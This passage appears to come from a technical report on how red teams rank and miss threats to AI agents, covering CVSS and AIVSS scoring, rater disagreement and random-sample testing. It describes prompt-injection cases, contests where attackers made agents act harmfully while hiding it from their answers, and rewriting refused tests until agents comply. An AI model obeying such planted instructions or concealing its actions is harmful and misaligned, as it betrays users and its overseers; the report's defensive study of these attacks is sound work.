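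Assessors can follow a chain too far or not far enough, and according to Feng and colleagues, CVSS doesn't define where to stop. A reviewer can still catch the worst omissions by looking for low scores justified with "the attacker would first need X" and checking whether another finding on the list gives the attacker X.

### Threats filed under another team's heading

Large organisations often keep more than one severity ranking. Security staff might rank ways to steal data while safety staff rank ways to draw out harmful text, each with their own budget and cutoff. A threat put on the wrong list is compared with the wrong threats. When OpenAI closed the report on planted ChatGPT memories as a "Model Safety Issue", it removed the problem from the queue where staff would normally compare it with other ways to attack a user's account.

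The borders between categories are hard to draw. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, sorts risks into ten categories (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). An email with hidden instructions comes under "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation", but instructions hidden in a tool's description come under "Agentic AI Tool Misuse", even though the attacker's technique is the same. If a company gives these categories to different teams, it could end up with two modest scores for prompt injection and nobody responsible for the whole threat.

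A category on one list can also be missing from another. OWASP's top-ten list for agents has a separate item for rogue agents, but AIVSS has no category for them because OWASP treats them there as the result of failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement. OWASP publishes a table that maps one list onto the other, so a careful reader can still trace the risk, but a company with two internal lists may have no such table.

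Referrals usually leave a record, so a reviewer can check whether each threat that one team passed to another has a score on the receiving team's list. If it doesn't, no team has ranked it.

### Scores older than the agent

The CVSS base score, the number people usually quote, leaves out anything that changes over time or differs between users. CVSS has optional adjustments for both, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US National Vulnerability Database doesn't provide them by default. This omission is tolerable for a flaw in a program that rarely changes, but an agent's score can go out of date as soon as somebody gives the agent a new tool.

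In AIVSS the dependence on tools is explicit. OWASP's formula is:

score = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*] × *M*

*B* is the flaw's CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools and memory, and the assessor sets each of the ten at 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* depends on whether anyone has a working exploit, and *M* lowers the score by up to a third if the agent has good defences.

Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0 and sits in an agent that only reads records and drafts replies for a person to approve. The agent's factors add up to 3, somebody has demonstrated an exploit (*T* = 0.97), and the agent has no special defences (*M* = 1). The score is 5 + 5 × 0.3 × 0.97 ≈ 6.5, which is Medium. The company then lets the agent write to its customer database without approval. The factors for tools and autonomy both go from 0 to 1, which raises the sum to 5 and the score to 7.4, which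 is High, even though the flaw itself hasn't changed.

The formula helps only if somebody recalculates it. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* warns that ordinary reviews may not work well when agents' tools change faster than organisations can assess them. The evidence of drift is better for conventional software. Hellsten and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues, who followed one scoring system's forecasts of exploitation for 360 days. On an average day 677 flaws changed score, and increases were more than three times as likely as decreases. Medium-severity flaws had the highest proportion of increases, so a team that sets its cutoff just above medium could overlook flaws whose forecast risk of exploitation has risen.

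Stale scores are the easiest of the five causes to detect. If the agent's tools or permissions changed after the date on the score, the score applies to an earlier version of the agent. A score without a date should also count as stale.

### Failures that don't repeat on demand

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack on an agent may work once and then fail several times. If a reported attack works 3% of the time, as in the AI Security Institute's exercise, and a reviewer tries it five times, the chance that all five attempts fail is 0.97⁵, or 86%, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker who sends the same email to 100 people has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

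Reviewers have good reasons to ask for a reproducible example, because many reports describe things that never happened, and a rare failure does less damage than a constant one, other things being equal. CVSS also lowers the score when an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. By contrast, one of the ten factors in OWASP's AIVSS raises the score when an agent's behaviour varies.

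How much a low success rate should reduce a severity rating depends on how easily an attacker can try again. Email attacks take almost no effort to repeat, so a low success rate should barely reduce their rating. A failure that needs a coincidence nobody can arrange, such as two users' sessions overlapping in a particular way, deserves a larger reduction for likelihood, though its impact may still be severe.

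A verdict of "not reproducible" is reasonable if the reviewer recorded the number of attempts, the model version and which tools were enabled. Without those details, it could mean only that one attempt failed on a different configuration.

### The feedback loop that protects a low rank

A threat below the cutoff produces no findings, so the team keeps its likelihood rating low at the next planning round. Testers spend their weeks on the threats above the cutoff, so those threats do produce findings, which seem to confirm that they belonged at the top.

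Treating an absence of findings as evidence of safety is a mistake when nobody has looked. Suppose a configuration has a 10% chance of a severe problem, and a test would detect such a problem 80% of the time. After a clean test, the chance falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. After a year without testing, it is still 10%, because an untested configuration produces no findings whether or not it has the problem. A year without findings is slightly more informative if outsiders were attacking the product and the company would have noticed, but neither is safe to assume for an agent released last month.

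The loop can also be part of a scoring formula. In AIVSS, *T* is 0.97 for a flaw with a demonstrated exploit but only 0.50 for one with no known exploit. The agent with write access to the customer database scored 7.4. If nobody had tried to exploit its flaw, it would have scored 6.3 and dropped from High to Medium because of the lack of testing. OWASP reduces this danger by recommending 0.97 as the default, reasoning that attackers can quickly turn a description of an agent's flaw into an attack. The loop occurs only if a team overrides that default.

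Other systems similarly depend on attention. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days, and Koscinski and colleagues list online mentions and public exploit code among its inputs. VPN Central reports that the number of security advisories about agent software appears to depend on adoption and community activity, as well as on the agents' autonomy. A popular product can therefore have more advisories than an obscure one even if it is no less safe.

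This cause makes the other four worse. If a team scores a chain wrongly but tests the configuration anyway, the testers may discover the mistake. If the score falls below the cutoff, the chain goes untested and nothing in the process will correct it. A reviewer can find these cases by comparing the hours of testing with the number of findings for each row. A row with zero hours and zero findings has no evidence behind it, whatever its likelihood score.

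### People who rate the same flaw

Even a team that avoids all five mistakes depends on someone's judgement. The best evidence on how consistent such judgements are comes from conventional software. An assessor using CVSS rates a flaw on eight metrics, and a formula turns those ratings into the base score. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common kinds of flaw and found that the ratings were inconsistent on three metrics: attack vector, user interaction and scope.

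Two of these metrics are especially hard to apply to agents. User interaction measures whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part. It is unclear whether a user takes part in an attack by asking her agent to summarise the morning's mail. Scope measures whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component's security authority, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it does when a mail assistant leaks files from a shared drive. If people experienced with these metrics can't agree on how to score well-known software flaws, they will probably do no better with agents.

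Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. That figure is a share of people, not of ratings, and each person rated several flaws. It is still high for a system meant to give the same result whoever uses it.

Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with the CVSS metrics themselves than with raters' experience or knowledge of the documentation. Training may therefore not help much, even though 30% of those surveyed had never read the documentation. About 85% of respondents called CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

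A planner's scores are probably less consistent than these, because the participants had a description of a specific flaw, while a planner often has only a general idea of a threat. If the cutoff comes after 40th place, a configuration ranked 45th may therefore be left out while one ranked 35th is included only because somebody rated them on different days.

### Scoring systems that give different orders

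Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems on the same 600 Microsoft flaws, published between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, a decision tree called SSVC that recommends how urgently to act, and an Exploitability Index that combines a neural network with the product's history of exploited flaws. They sorted the scores into bands and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03.

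Only five flaws appeared in all four top-100 lists. That is more than the average of about 0.5 that four unrelated lists of exactly 100 would share, but tied scores made some of the lists much longer, which makes accidental overlap more likely. CVSS gave 178 flaws the same score as the one in 20th place, so a team with time for 20 flaws would have had to choose among them some other way.

The kappa values probably exaggerate the disagreement. EPSS scores nearly every flaw very low, while CVSS scores most of them high, so the two rarely put a flaw in the same band even when they rank flaws in a similar order. Koscinski and colleagues also compared the rankings and found weak to moderate correlations between CVSS, EPSS and the Exploitability Index.

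The systems' designers wanted to measure different things, so low agreement doesn't show that any of the systems is wrong. A flaw can be very damaging but unlikely to attract attackers this month. Koscinski and colleagues therefore advise against averaging the scores, and suggest that an organisation treat each one as advice and interpret it according to what it needs to protect.

Koscinski and colleagues also checked whether EPSS's forecasts came true, which is a fairer test of a forecasting system. They used a different sample, the 1,226 flaws that the US government then listed as known to have been exploited. Only 19.9% had ever reached an EPSS probability of 0.5 before they joined the list. Another 22.4% had no EPSS score before then, and excluding them raises the share that reached 0.5 to about 26%.

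EPSS did poorly here partly because 0.5 is a demanding threshold for a forecast that covers only 30 days. A flaw with a probability of 0.2 would still rank near the top of most lists, and planners care about rank. The missing scores are a more serious problem, because a system can't rank a flaw it hasn't scored. CVSS gave high scores to 12 of the 13 exploited flaws among the 600, but it put more than half of all 600 in its top three bands, so it wasn't very selective.

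Hellsten and colleagues repeated the comparison in September 2026 on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015. They replaced the Exploitability Index with IronMiner, a threat-intelligence score from Lockheed Martin, where several of the researchers work. IronMiner and EPSS both estimate exploitation, and they gave similar orders when EPSS forecasts were extended to a full year, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means an identical order. Both correlated only moderately with CVSS, and SSVC had little in common with any of the other three.

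This pattern suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences in purpose rather than noise. A system can also be nearly useless for ranking in a particular setting. SSVC put 621 of the 659 records in its lowest category, "Track", which gives a planner no way to rank those records against each other.

### Language models as raters

Companies that receive more reports than they can read have a reason to let a language model score them. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws. They compared each model's score with the one the vendor and the researcher had agreed on. With prompting alone, the best models chose the correct severity level 49.58% of the time. Answering "Medium" every time would have been correct 39.17% of the time. One model reached 56.25% after further training, but Feng and colleagues call this figure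 optimistic because they chose the training settings using the same reports.

The models mostly overestimated severity. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overestimated 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues suggest that a low score is harder to justify than a high one. A single plausible attack is enough for a high score, but for a low score the assessor has to conclude that no worse attack exists, and reports seldom contain the evidence for that. When evidence was missing, the models tended to assume the worst, while the human triagers in the Notion and ChatGPT cases closed the reports.

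Inflated scores make a team more cautious, but they don't increase the number of tests it can run. If every score rose by one point, the order would stay the same and nothing would be lost. But minor flaws rise more than severe ones, which are already near the top of the scale. In the tests with a worked example, seven of the eight models put too many reports in the High class, with up to 123 where 77 belonged. A team that can test 40 configurations and has 80 rated High must leave out half of them, and it can't use the scores to choose which half. Overrated minor flaws then fill some of the 40 tests, and severe threats go untested just as they would if they had been scored too low.

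The models in the main test are old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. Feng and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, on four reports. It made no arithmetic errors, unlike some of the older models. But in one report, the researcher showed only that someone could change an account's email address without a password, and the model inferred a full account takeover, which the researcher had not claimed. It scored the flaw 6.1. When Feng and colleagues had the report rewritten to separate what the researcher demonstrated from what the researcher claimed, the score fell to 4.2. Four reports are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a stronger model can make this mistake.

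The US database rated the flaw 3.5 and the score agreed on Huntr was 8.1, so whether 6.1 was too high depends on which rating is right. The two published ratings differed for three of the four reports, so part of what Feng and colleagues count as model error may be ordinary disagreement between people.

### From CVSS to scores for agents

In an earlier study, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied CVSS, SSVC and two other conventional scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models, from prompt injection to model theft. The scores varied little from one attack to another, which would make them a poor basis for ranking. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute this to the systems' metrics, which were designed for technical faults such as data breaches and don't fit attacks on a model's decisions.

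Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the ratings came from three language models. The researchers averaged the models' answers and checked the reasoning themselves. If the models tended to give similar answers regardless of the attack, the scores would look uniform even with a good scoring system. Later results from Feng and colleagues make that a real possibility.

AIVSS is OWASP's attempt to improve on CVSS for agents. Its premise is that an agent increases the damage from an ordinary flaw, because it can combine flaws by itself and carry their effects into other systems. The formula starts from a CVSS score, so it inherits the disagreements between CVSS raters and adds ten more judgements, each on a three-point scale. But the ten factors at least make an assessor consider tools, autonomy and memory, which the CVSS base score leaves out.

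AIVSS also contains two conflicting rankings of its own categories. OWASP lists the ten risks in descending order of severity as judged by experts, and "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation", which covers the email with hidden instructions, comes last. A planner who used this list to prioritize tests would put indirect prompt injection at the bottom. But the same category ranks near the top in a December 2025 survey of the project's contributors, described in an appendix. The survey's average scores were close together, with the highest and lowest separated by at most 31% of the scale.

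### Correct ratings in the wrong order

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2008 that a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, can put risks in the wrong order even when people fill it in correctly. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of two fuel leaks, in which one leak spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably count as frequent. The matrix rates the small spill Medium because its impact is negligible, and the large one High. But five ounces an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the leak rated High.

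The error arises because each category covers a wide range. An event that happens five times an hour gets the same top frequency rating as one that happens once a week, though their rates differ by a factor of 840. The 1-to-5 scales that red teams use can hide similar differences. A team might give a likelihood of 5 both to an attack that arrives every week and to one that arrives every few minutes.

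Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that the problem is worst when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, so that more harmful events are less likely. Suppose a matrix has two scales running from 0 to 1, each divided at 0.5. It rates a threat High if both values are above 0.5, Low if both are below, and Medium otherwise. A threat with a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.14 and is rated Low. One with a likelihood of 0.7 and an impact of 0.05 has an expected harm of 0.035 but is rated Medium. If the two values add up to 0.75 for every threat on the list, as they do for this pair, every Low threat is worse than every Medium one, and choosing at random would be better than using the matrix.

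Real lists are unlikely to be so neat, but some negative correlation between severity and frequency is plausible for agents, because developers tend to protect the most damaging actions most strongly, which makes them rarer.

A matrix can still help people discuss which risks are high and which are low, as Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu acknowledge in their study of Cox's concern, which used public-health data on tainted blood. But it is dangerous to rely on it to separate threats near the cutoff. OWASP similarly tells AIVSS users to treat scores of 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical.

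A team can avoid the fuel-leak mistake by writing down estimated quantities, such as attempts per month and the loss from each success, and multiplying them. The estimates for a new threat will be rough, but if the planner writes "between once a week and once a year" instead of a likelihood of 3, the next reviewer can see how uncertain the planner was.

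## Estimating how much a ranking missed

In the invented example of 200 agent configurations, 20 have a severe problem, and the team tests only the 40 it ranked highest. The coverage gap is the share of those 20 that are among the 160 untested configurations. A team that doubts its scores can estimate roughly how large the gap would be for a good or a poor ranking, but measuring the actual gap requires data that hardly anyone collects.

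### Counting problems or counting harm

There are two ways to define the gap:

gap by count = severe configurations below the cutoff ÷ all severe configurations

gap by harm = sum of *p* × *h* below the cutoff ÷ sum of *p* × *h* over all configurations

Here *p* and *h* are the probability and harm from the earlier formula, and both have to be the true values. A team that puts its own scores into the second formula will make its ranking look better than it is, because it used those same scores to put the highest products above the cutoff.

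The gap by count and the gap by harm can differ widely when one problem is far more harmful than the rest. Suppose the team misses six of the 20 severe problems, so the gap by count is 30%. Nineteen of the problems would cost $100,000 each and one would cost $10 million, for a total of $11.9 million. If the team found the expensive problem, it missed $600,000 of harm, and the gap by harm is 5%. If the expensive problem is among the six it missed, it missed $10.5 million, and the gap is 88%.

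Harm matters more than the count to whoever sets the budget, because the company bears the consequences of harm. But in this example, the gap measured by harm depends almost entirely on where one configuration falls in the ranking, so it can't be estimated reliably from a few cases. The count varies less, so it is the better check on whether a ranking works.

### How the gap depends on the scores

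This estimate assumes that true severity and scored severity follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means that each forms a bell curve and a single correlation, ρ, describes how closely they move together. The scores rank every configuration correctly if ρ is 1 and carry no information if it is 0. As in the running example, the worst 10% of configurations count as severe, and the red team tests the top 20% by score.

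On a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a configuration is severe if its true severity is above 1.28, and the team tests it if its score is above 0.84. A configuration with true severity *t* gets a score that averages ρ*t* and has a variance of 1 − ρ². Its chance of falling below the cutoff is therefore

Φ[(0.84 − ρ*t*) / √(1 − ρ²)]

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Averaging this over all the severe configurations gives the gap by count:

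| Correlation between score and true severity | Severe configurations missed | Missed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 49% | about 10 |
| 0.7 | 31% | about 6 |
| 0.9 | 9% | about 2 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the scores account for about half the variation in severity (0.7² = 0.49). The team finds about 14 severe configurations, compared with four if it had chosen at random. The ranking is therefore useful, but it still leaves about six severe configurations untested.

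More testing can make up for mediocre scores. If the team in the 0.7 row tested 80 configurations instead of 40, it would miss about two severe ones instead of six. Raising the correlation to 0.9 and still testing 40 would work about as well. A manager can estimate the cost of the extra 40 tester-weeks, but nobody knows what it would cost to reach 0.9.

A team can find an upper limit on the correlation between its scores and true severity by having two people score the same configurations without conferring. It can't calculate the correlation itself without knowing the true severity of configurations it hasn't tested. If the two people are about equally reliable, neither one's correlation with true severity can exceed the square root of the correlation between their scores. If their scores correlate at 0.5, the limit is about 0.71, and the team should expect to miss at least 30% of its severe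 configurations. The correlation with true severity could be much lower than the limit, because two people can agree by making the same mistake.

### What the normal model leaves out

In this model, the worst problems are the easiest to catch. At a correlation of 0.7, a configuration that barely counts as severe has a 47% chance of falling below the cutoff, compared with about 9% for one among the worst 1%. Real scores may not be more accurate for the worst problems. If harm has a heavy tail, meaning that a few cases account for most of the total, a scale that stops at 5 can give the same score to a $1 million loss and a $100 million one. Attack chains such as EchoLeak are also an exception to the model's pattern.

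The model also assumes that the team's mistakes are unrelated to each other. If they are, and the correlation is 0.7, the team would usually miss between four and eight of the 20 severe configurations. But suppose eight of the 20 are vulnerable to hidden instructions, and the team believes no outsider would bother to plant any. All eight would then fall below the cutoff, and the gap would be at least 40% however well the team scored the other 12.

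Finally, the model starts from a complete list. Estimating how many threats are missing from the list requires a different method.

### Comparing two teams' lists

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging and releasing one group of animals, then catching a second group later. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that if every animal is equally likely to be caught, the tagged share of the second group should roughly equal the share of the whole population caught the first time.

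Two teams can do the same with threats if they write their lists separately. Say one team lists 30 threats, another lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30 threats, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the threats there are, its 24 entries imply a total of 40:

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the lists contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different threats, so about four are missing from both. Even if the assumptions hold, an estimate based on such small numbers has a standard error of about three, and the number missing could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nine.

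Security researchers have adapted the method to software. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which code reviewers find flaws but leave them unfixed, to see whether the company's testers find the same ones. Another option is to plant flaws and count how many the testers catch. An estimate of remaining flaws is less useful when developers change the code quickly. The same problem arises with agents that keep gaining tools.

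The main weakness is that teams tend to think alike. Suppose there are 60 threats, 40 of them fairly obvious and 20 so unfamiliar that neither team would think of them. The first team lists 75% of the obvious ones and the second lists 60%. Their lists then contain 30 and 24 threats with 18 in common, as before, so the estimate is still 40. That implies four threats are missing from both lists, when 24 are. The estimate would be the same if there were 200 unfamiliar threats.

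Similar training also makes the estimate too low by increasing the overlap. If all 24 of the second team's threats are already on the first team's list, the formula gives 30 × 24 / 24 = 30, which would mean that nothing is missing. Dividing the work between teams makes the estimate too high. If a security team and a safety team each keep to their own subject and share only nine entries, the estimate rises to 30 × 24 / 9 = 80.

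The estimate also depends on which entries a reviewer counts as matches. One team might write "hidden instructions in email" and the other "data theft through the mail assistant". If a generous reviewer finds 20 matches, the estimated total is 36 threats, with two missing from both lists. If a strict reviewer finds 15, the estimated total is 48, with nine missing. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects overlap estimates for fuzzing, a kind of automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because the captures are not statistically independent. Both problems also apply to threat lists.

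*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate models that allow for some bugs being harder to find than others and some testers being more skilled. These models can correct for threats that people seldom think of, but no overlap method can count a threat that every tester is certain to overlook. When the teams have similar backgrounds, a planner should treat an estimate of 40 as "at least 40".

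A single team can use a related method if it records how often each kind of failure turns up. When many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others the team hasn't seen. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next finding is a new kind is *s*/*n*, where *n* is the number of findings and *s* is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a team has 200 successful attacks and 10 kinds have appeared once, its next success has about a 5% chance of being a new kind.

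*STADS* (2018) uses this estimate to judge how much a fuzzer still has to discover. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tests it on simulated populations of bugs, where the true figure is known. In samples of 25, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%. The average estimate was never below the true figure at any sample size. But the method only predicts what more testing of the same kind would find, so a team can't use it to estimate what lies below the cutoff.

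### Exploited software flaws below the cutoff

In conventional software, researchers can count the exploited flaws that a severity cutoff would have missed, using a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Koscinski and colleagues used the same list to check EPSS forecasts.

CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities had 1,488 entries in January 2026, according to *KEVology* by Beardsley, who used to run the list. CVSS rated 32.7% of them Critical, 50.9% High, 15.9% Medium and 0.6% Low. A team that dealt only with High and Critical flaws would have missed about 16% of the list, and one that dealt only with Critical flaws would have missed 67%. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports similar results. Choosing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more missed 17.9% of exploited flaws, and raising the threshold to 9.1 missed 66.5%.

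A threshold of 7 misses only 16% to 18%, but it selects 58.1% of all published flaws, which is too many for a team that can handle only a fifth of its list. Some of these ratings may also reflect what people learned later, because severity scores can change and CISA has filled in scores for listed flaws that lacked them.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, deal with both problems. They reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores that each flaw had 30 days after publication, picked a fixed percentage of flaws from the top of each ranking, and checked which flaws CISA added to its list in the following 180 days. Of the 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, CISA added 40 within those 180 days. The table shows the share of the 40 that each method missed and the share that random selection would be expected to miss.

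| Share of flaws selected | Missed at random | Missed by CVSS | Missed by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 88% | 80% |
| 5% | 95% | 88% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% | 50% |

Both systems did better than chance, but each missed at least half of the flaws that mattered. At 5%, 21 of the 40 were on neither list. In the normal model, the 5% results correspond to correlations of roughly 0.15 for CVSS and 0.4 for EPSS. These correlations are loose conversions from only 40 cases, and they measure how well the scores predict listing by CISA, which CVSS was not designed to do.

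Ties made the CVSS result partly arbitrary. Flaws tied at a score of 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on its 5% list. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the ties by publication date and caught five exploited flaws, but other choices among the tied flaws could have caught anywhere from three to nine. EPSS was ahead in 2025 whichever tied flaws they chose. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught four of 11 and EPSS three, but breaking the ties differently could have put EPSS ahead. Anyone whose cutoff falls among equal scores should write down the rule for breaking ties, because it determines which of the tied items get tested.

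These percentages can't be applied directly to agents, because they cover flaws that somebody had already found and described, while a red team ranks problems that may not exist. CISA's list also records exploitation rather than severity, and it is incomplete. Beardsley explains that a flaw can be listed only if it has a CVE number, a workable fix or other remedy, exploitation that CISA has confirmed, and some relevance to the US government. The coding-tool flaws that Guan reported had no CVE numbers, so they couldn't have joined the list even if criminals had used them. Still, the software figures show that a widely used score can beat chance and leave most of the exploited flaws below a realistic cutoff.

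### Generating a wider range of tests

The closest evidence for agents comes from comparing standard tests with broader ones. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generates test cases from a description of an agent's tools. For each category of risk, such as leaking private data, a language model lists six specific bad outcomes, then writes five test cases for each outcome. The model is given the cases it has already written and must write one that reaches the same outcome by a new route. For example, one case might have the agent email someone's bank details, and the next might have it post them on social media.

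The researchers report 2 to 2.5 times the coverage of risk outcomes and tool-call paths, the sequences of tools an agent uses. They tried the generator on 16 simulated agents, with four risk categories for each. Its 30 cases per category covered an average of 28.4 different paths, compared with 15.6 when the same model wrote 30 cases without seeing its earlier ones.

Agent-SafetyBench, a fixed benchmark, covered only 5.8 paths, but it has 429 tests and the generator wrote 1,920. When Zhou and colleagues cut their own set to 429 tests, it covered 6.6 paths, 14% more than the benchmark. The gap could hardly have been larger, because 429 tests spread over 64 pairs of agent and category come to only 6.7 each. The generator's advantage therefore comes largely from being able to keep writing tests that don't repeat each other.

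A new path may contain no severe problem. No one knows how many paths or outcomes exist in total, so doubling coverage could mean going from 40% to 80% or from 1% to 2%.

In the same study, some test cases failed at first because the agent refused. A second model then rewrote those cases using a record of what the agent had done, and within three attempts it got 37% to 64% of them to succeed, depending on the target model and its safety instructions. A tester who stopped at the refusal would have marked all of them as safe. The exact percentages may not hold for a real product, because the agents used simulated tools and a language model judged the outcomes, but a team can still record how hard it tried before declaring a configuration clean.

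### What public competitions found

Competitions bring in many more attackers than a company's own red team has. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest behind the AI Security Institute's figure of 1.8 million attacks. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios over a month, and every model eventually failed on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted. Indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A team that tested its agents mainly through the chat window would have badly underestimated how vulnerable they were.

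The organisers, Gray Swan, later ran a contest devoted to indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times. Against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, they succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and on 13 of 37 target behaviours, while two other models were compromised on every behaviour tested.

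Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of levelling off. This doesn't show that attackers kept finding new flaws, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. Someone with a working trick could reword it and score again, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that some sudden increases came from people reusing an effective strategy.

The analysis of the attacks is more useful for judging what a small team might miss. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant contributed every attack of this type, and three of the four other widely effective templates also came from one person each. A company with ten testers could easily have nobody who would think of these templates.

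The 44 attacks in the researchers' test set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. A team that builds its standard tests from attacks collected on a weak model may therefore wrongly conclude that a stronger model is safe.

CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the contest results, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that people who adapt their attacks test models better than fixed benchmarks do, especially models that already resist known attacks. Zou goes further in *Current State of AI Agent Security* and says fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security. He works for Gray Swan, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the contest results support him.

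Competitions still can't measure the coverage gap. The organisers choose the scenarios and tell participants which harmful action to produce, so participants can find new attacks on a listed threat but not a threat missing from the list. Participants in the indirect-injection contest also saw the conversation their text would enter, which real attackers usually can't see. The success rates are therefore closer to an upper limit for attacks of that kind than to a forecast, and they come from settings built for the contest, not from products customers use.

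According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the indirect-injection contest several times and is running a three-week public bounty against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a working product. The report gives no results.

### No published gap for an agent product

No developer is known to have published its coverage gap for a deployed agent product. Outsiders can't calculate one, even from the results of a large bounty, because they don't know which threats the developer ranked low. Measuring the gap requires a ranking saved before testing began and some evidence about threats below the cutoff. A team could get that evidence by testing randomly chosen configurations or, more slowly, by comparing later incidents with the saved ranking.

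Until a team has such evidence, any estimate of its gap depends on an assumed correlation, which the team should state next to the estimate. If the team in the running example assumes a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7, it should plan for six to ten of its 20 severe configurations to be untested, and for more if its threat list is incomplete.

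## Reserving part of the budget for random selection

A team can replace the assumed correlation with evidence by reserving some of its testing effort for configurations chosen at random, whatever their rank. This reserved random sample also breaks the feedback loop that keeps threats ranked low, because low-ranked configurations can now be tested. Tax authorities and software testers have used random selection for decades, and OpenAI now applies it to chat traffic. No developer is known to have published results from using it to check a severity ranking of agents.

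### Setting up the draw

In the running example, the team has tested 40 of its 200 configurations. At a correlation of 0.7, about six of the other 160 are severe. Suppose a manager adds four tester-weeks to the original 40. The team could spend them on 20 one-day probes of configurations drawn from the 160.

The team first needs a list of every running configuration, including any that nobody scored. It then divides the list into groups using facts it can look up. Say 40 of the 160 configurations both read content from outsiders and can act without a person's approval, and the other 120 don't. If the team draws ten from each group, each configuration has a one-in-four chance of being probed in the small group and a one-in-12 chance in the large one. If four of the six severe configurations are in the small group, the chance of drawing at least one is 75%, up from 56% without groups. If all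 six are in the large group, the chance falls to 41%.

Whoever runs a computerized random draw could try several seeds (the starting numbers for a random-number generator) and keep the draw they like best. *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined this risk in random tax audits. The US Internal Revenue Service had used computer programs to select its original samples at random, but it had not chosen seeds independently before drawing smaller samples from them. A red team can have someone outside the team choose the seed and write it down before the draw.

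Every probe should have the same length and the same minimum content. In a one-day probe, a tester might plant an instruction in each kind of content the agent reads and try to make each of its tools do something the user didn't ask for. The tester shouldn't know the configuration's rank, since someone who expects to find nothing will probably try less hard. If an attack looks promising at the end of the day, the team can continue, but the extra time should come from the ordinary budget, and the records should show what the tester found on the first day. Otherwise, some probes have a better chance of finding a flaw than others, and the team can't combine their results.

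The team also has to keep full records of the probes that find nothing. Without them, it knows how many flaws it found but not how many configurations it checked. A configuration that a tester can't access should stay in the records as missing, because substituting an easier one would bias the sample towards configurations that are easy to test.

To estimate the total number of severe configurations, the team divides each find by the chance its configuration had of being drawn, a method called Horvitz-Thompson weighting. A find in the small group counts as four severe configurations and a find in the large group as 12. If the probes find two in the small group and none in the large one, the estimate is 8 of the 160. Ignoring the groups would double the estimate to 2/20 × 160 = 16, because the team drew more heavily where it expected trouble.

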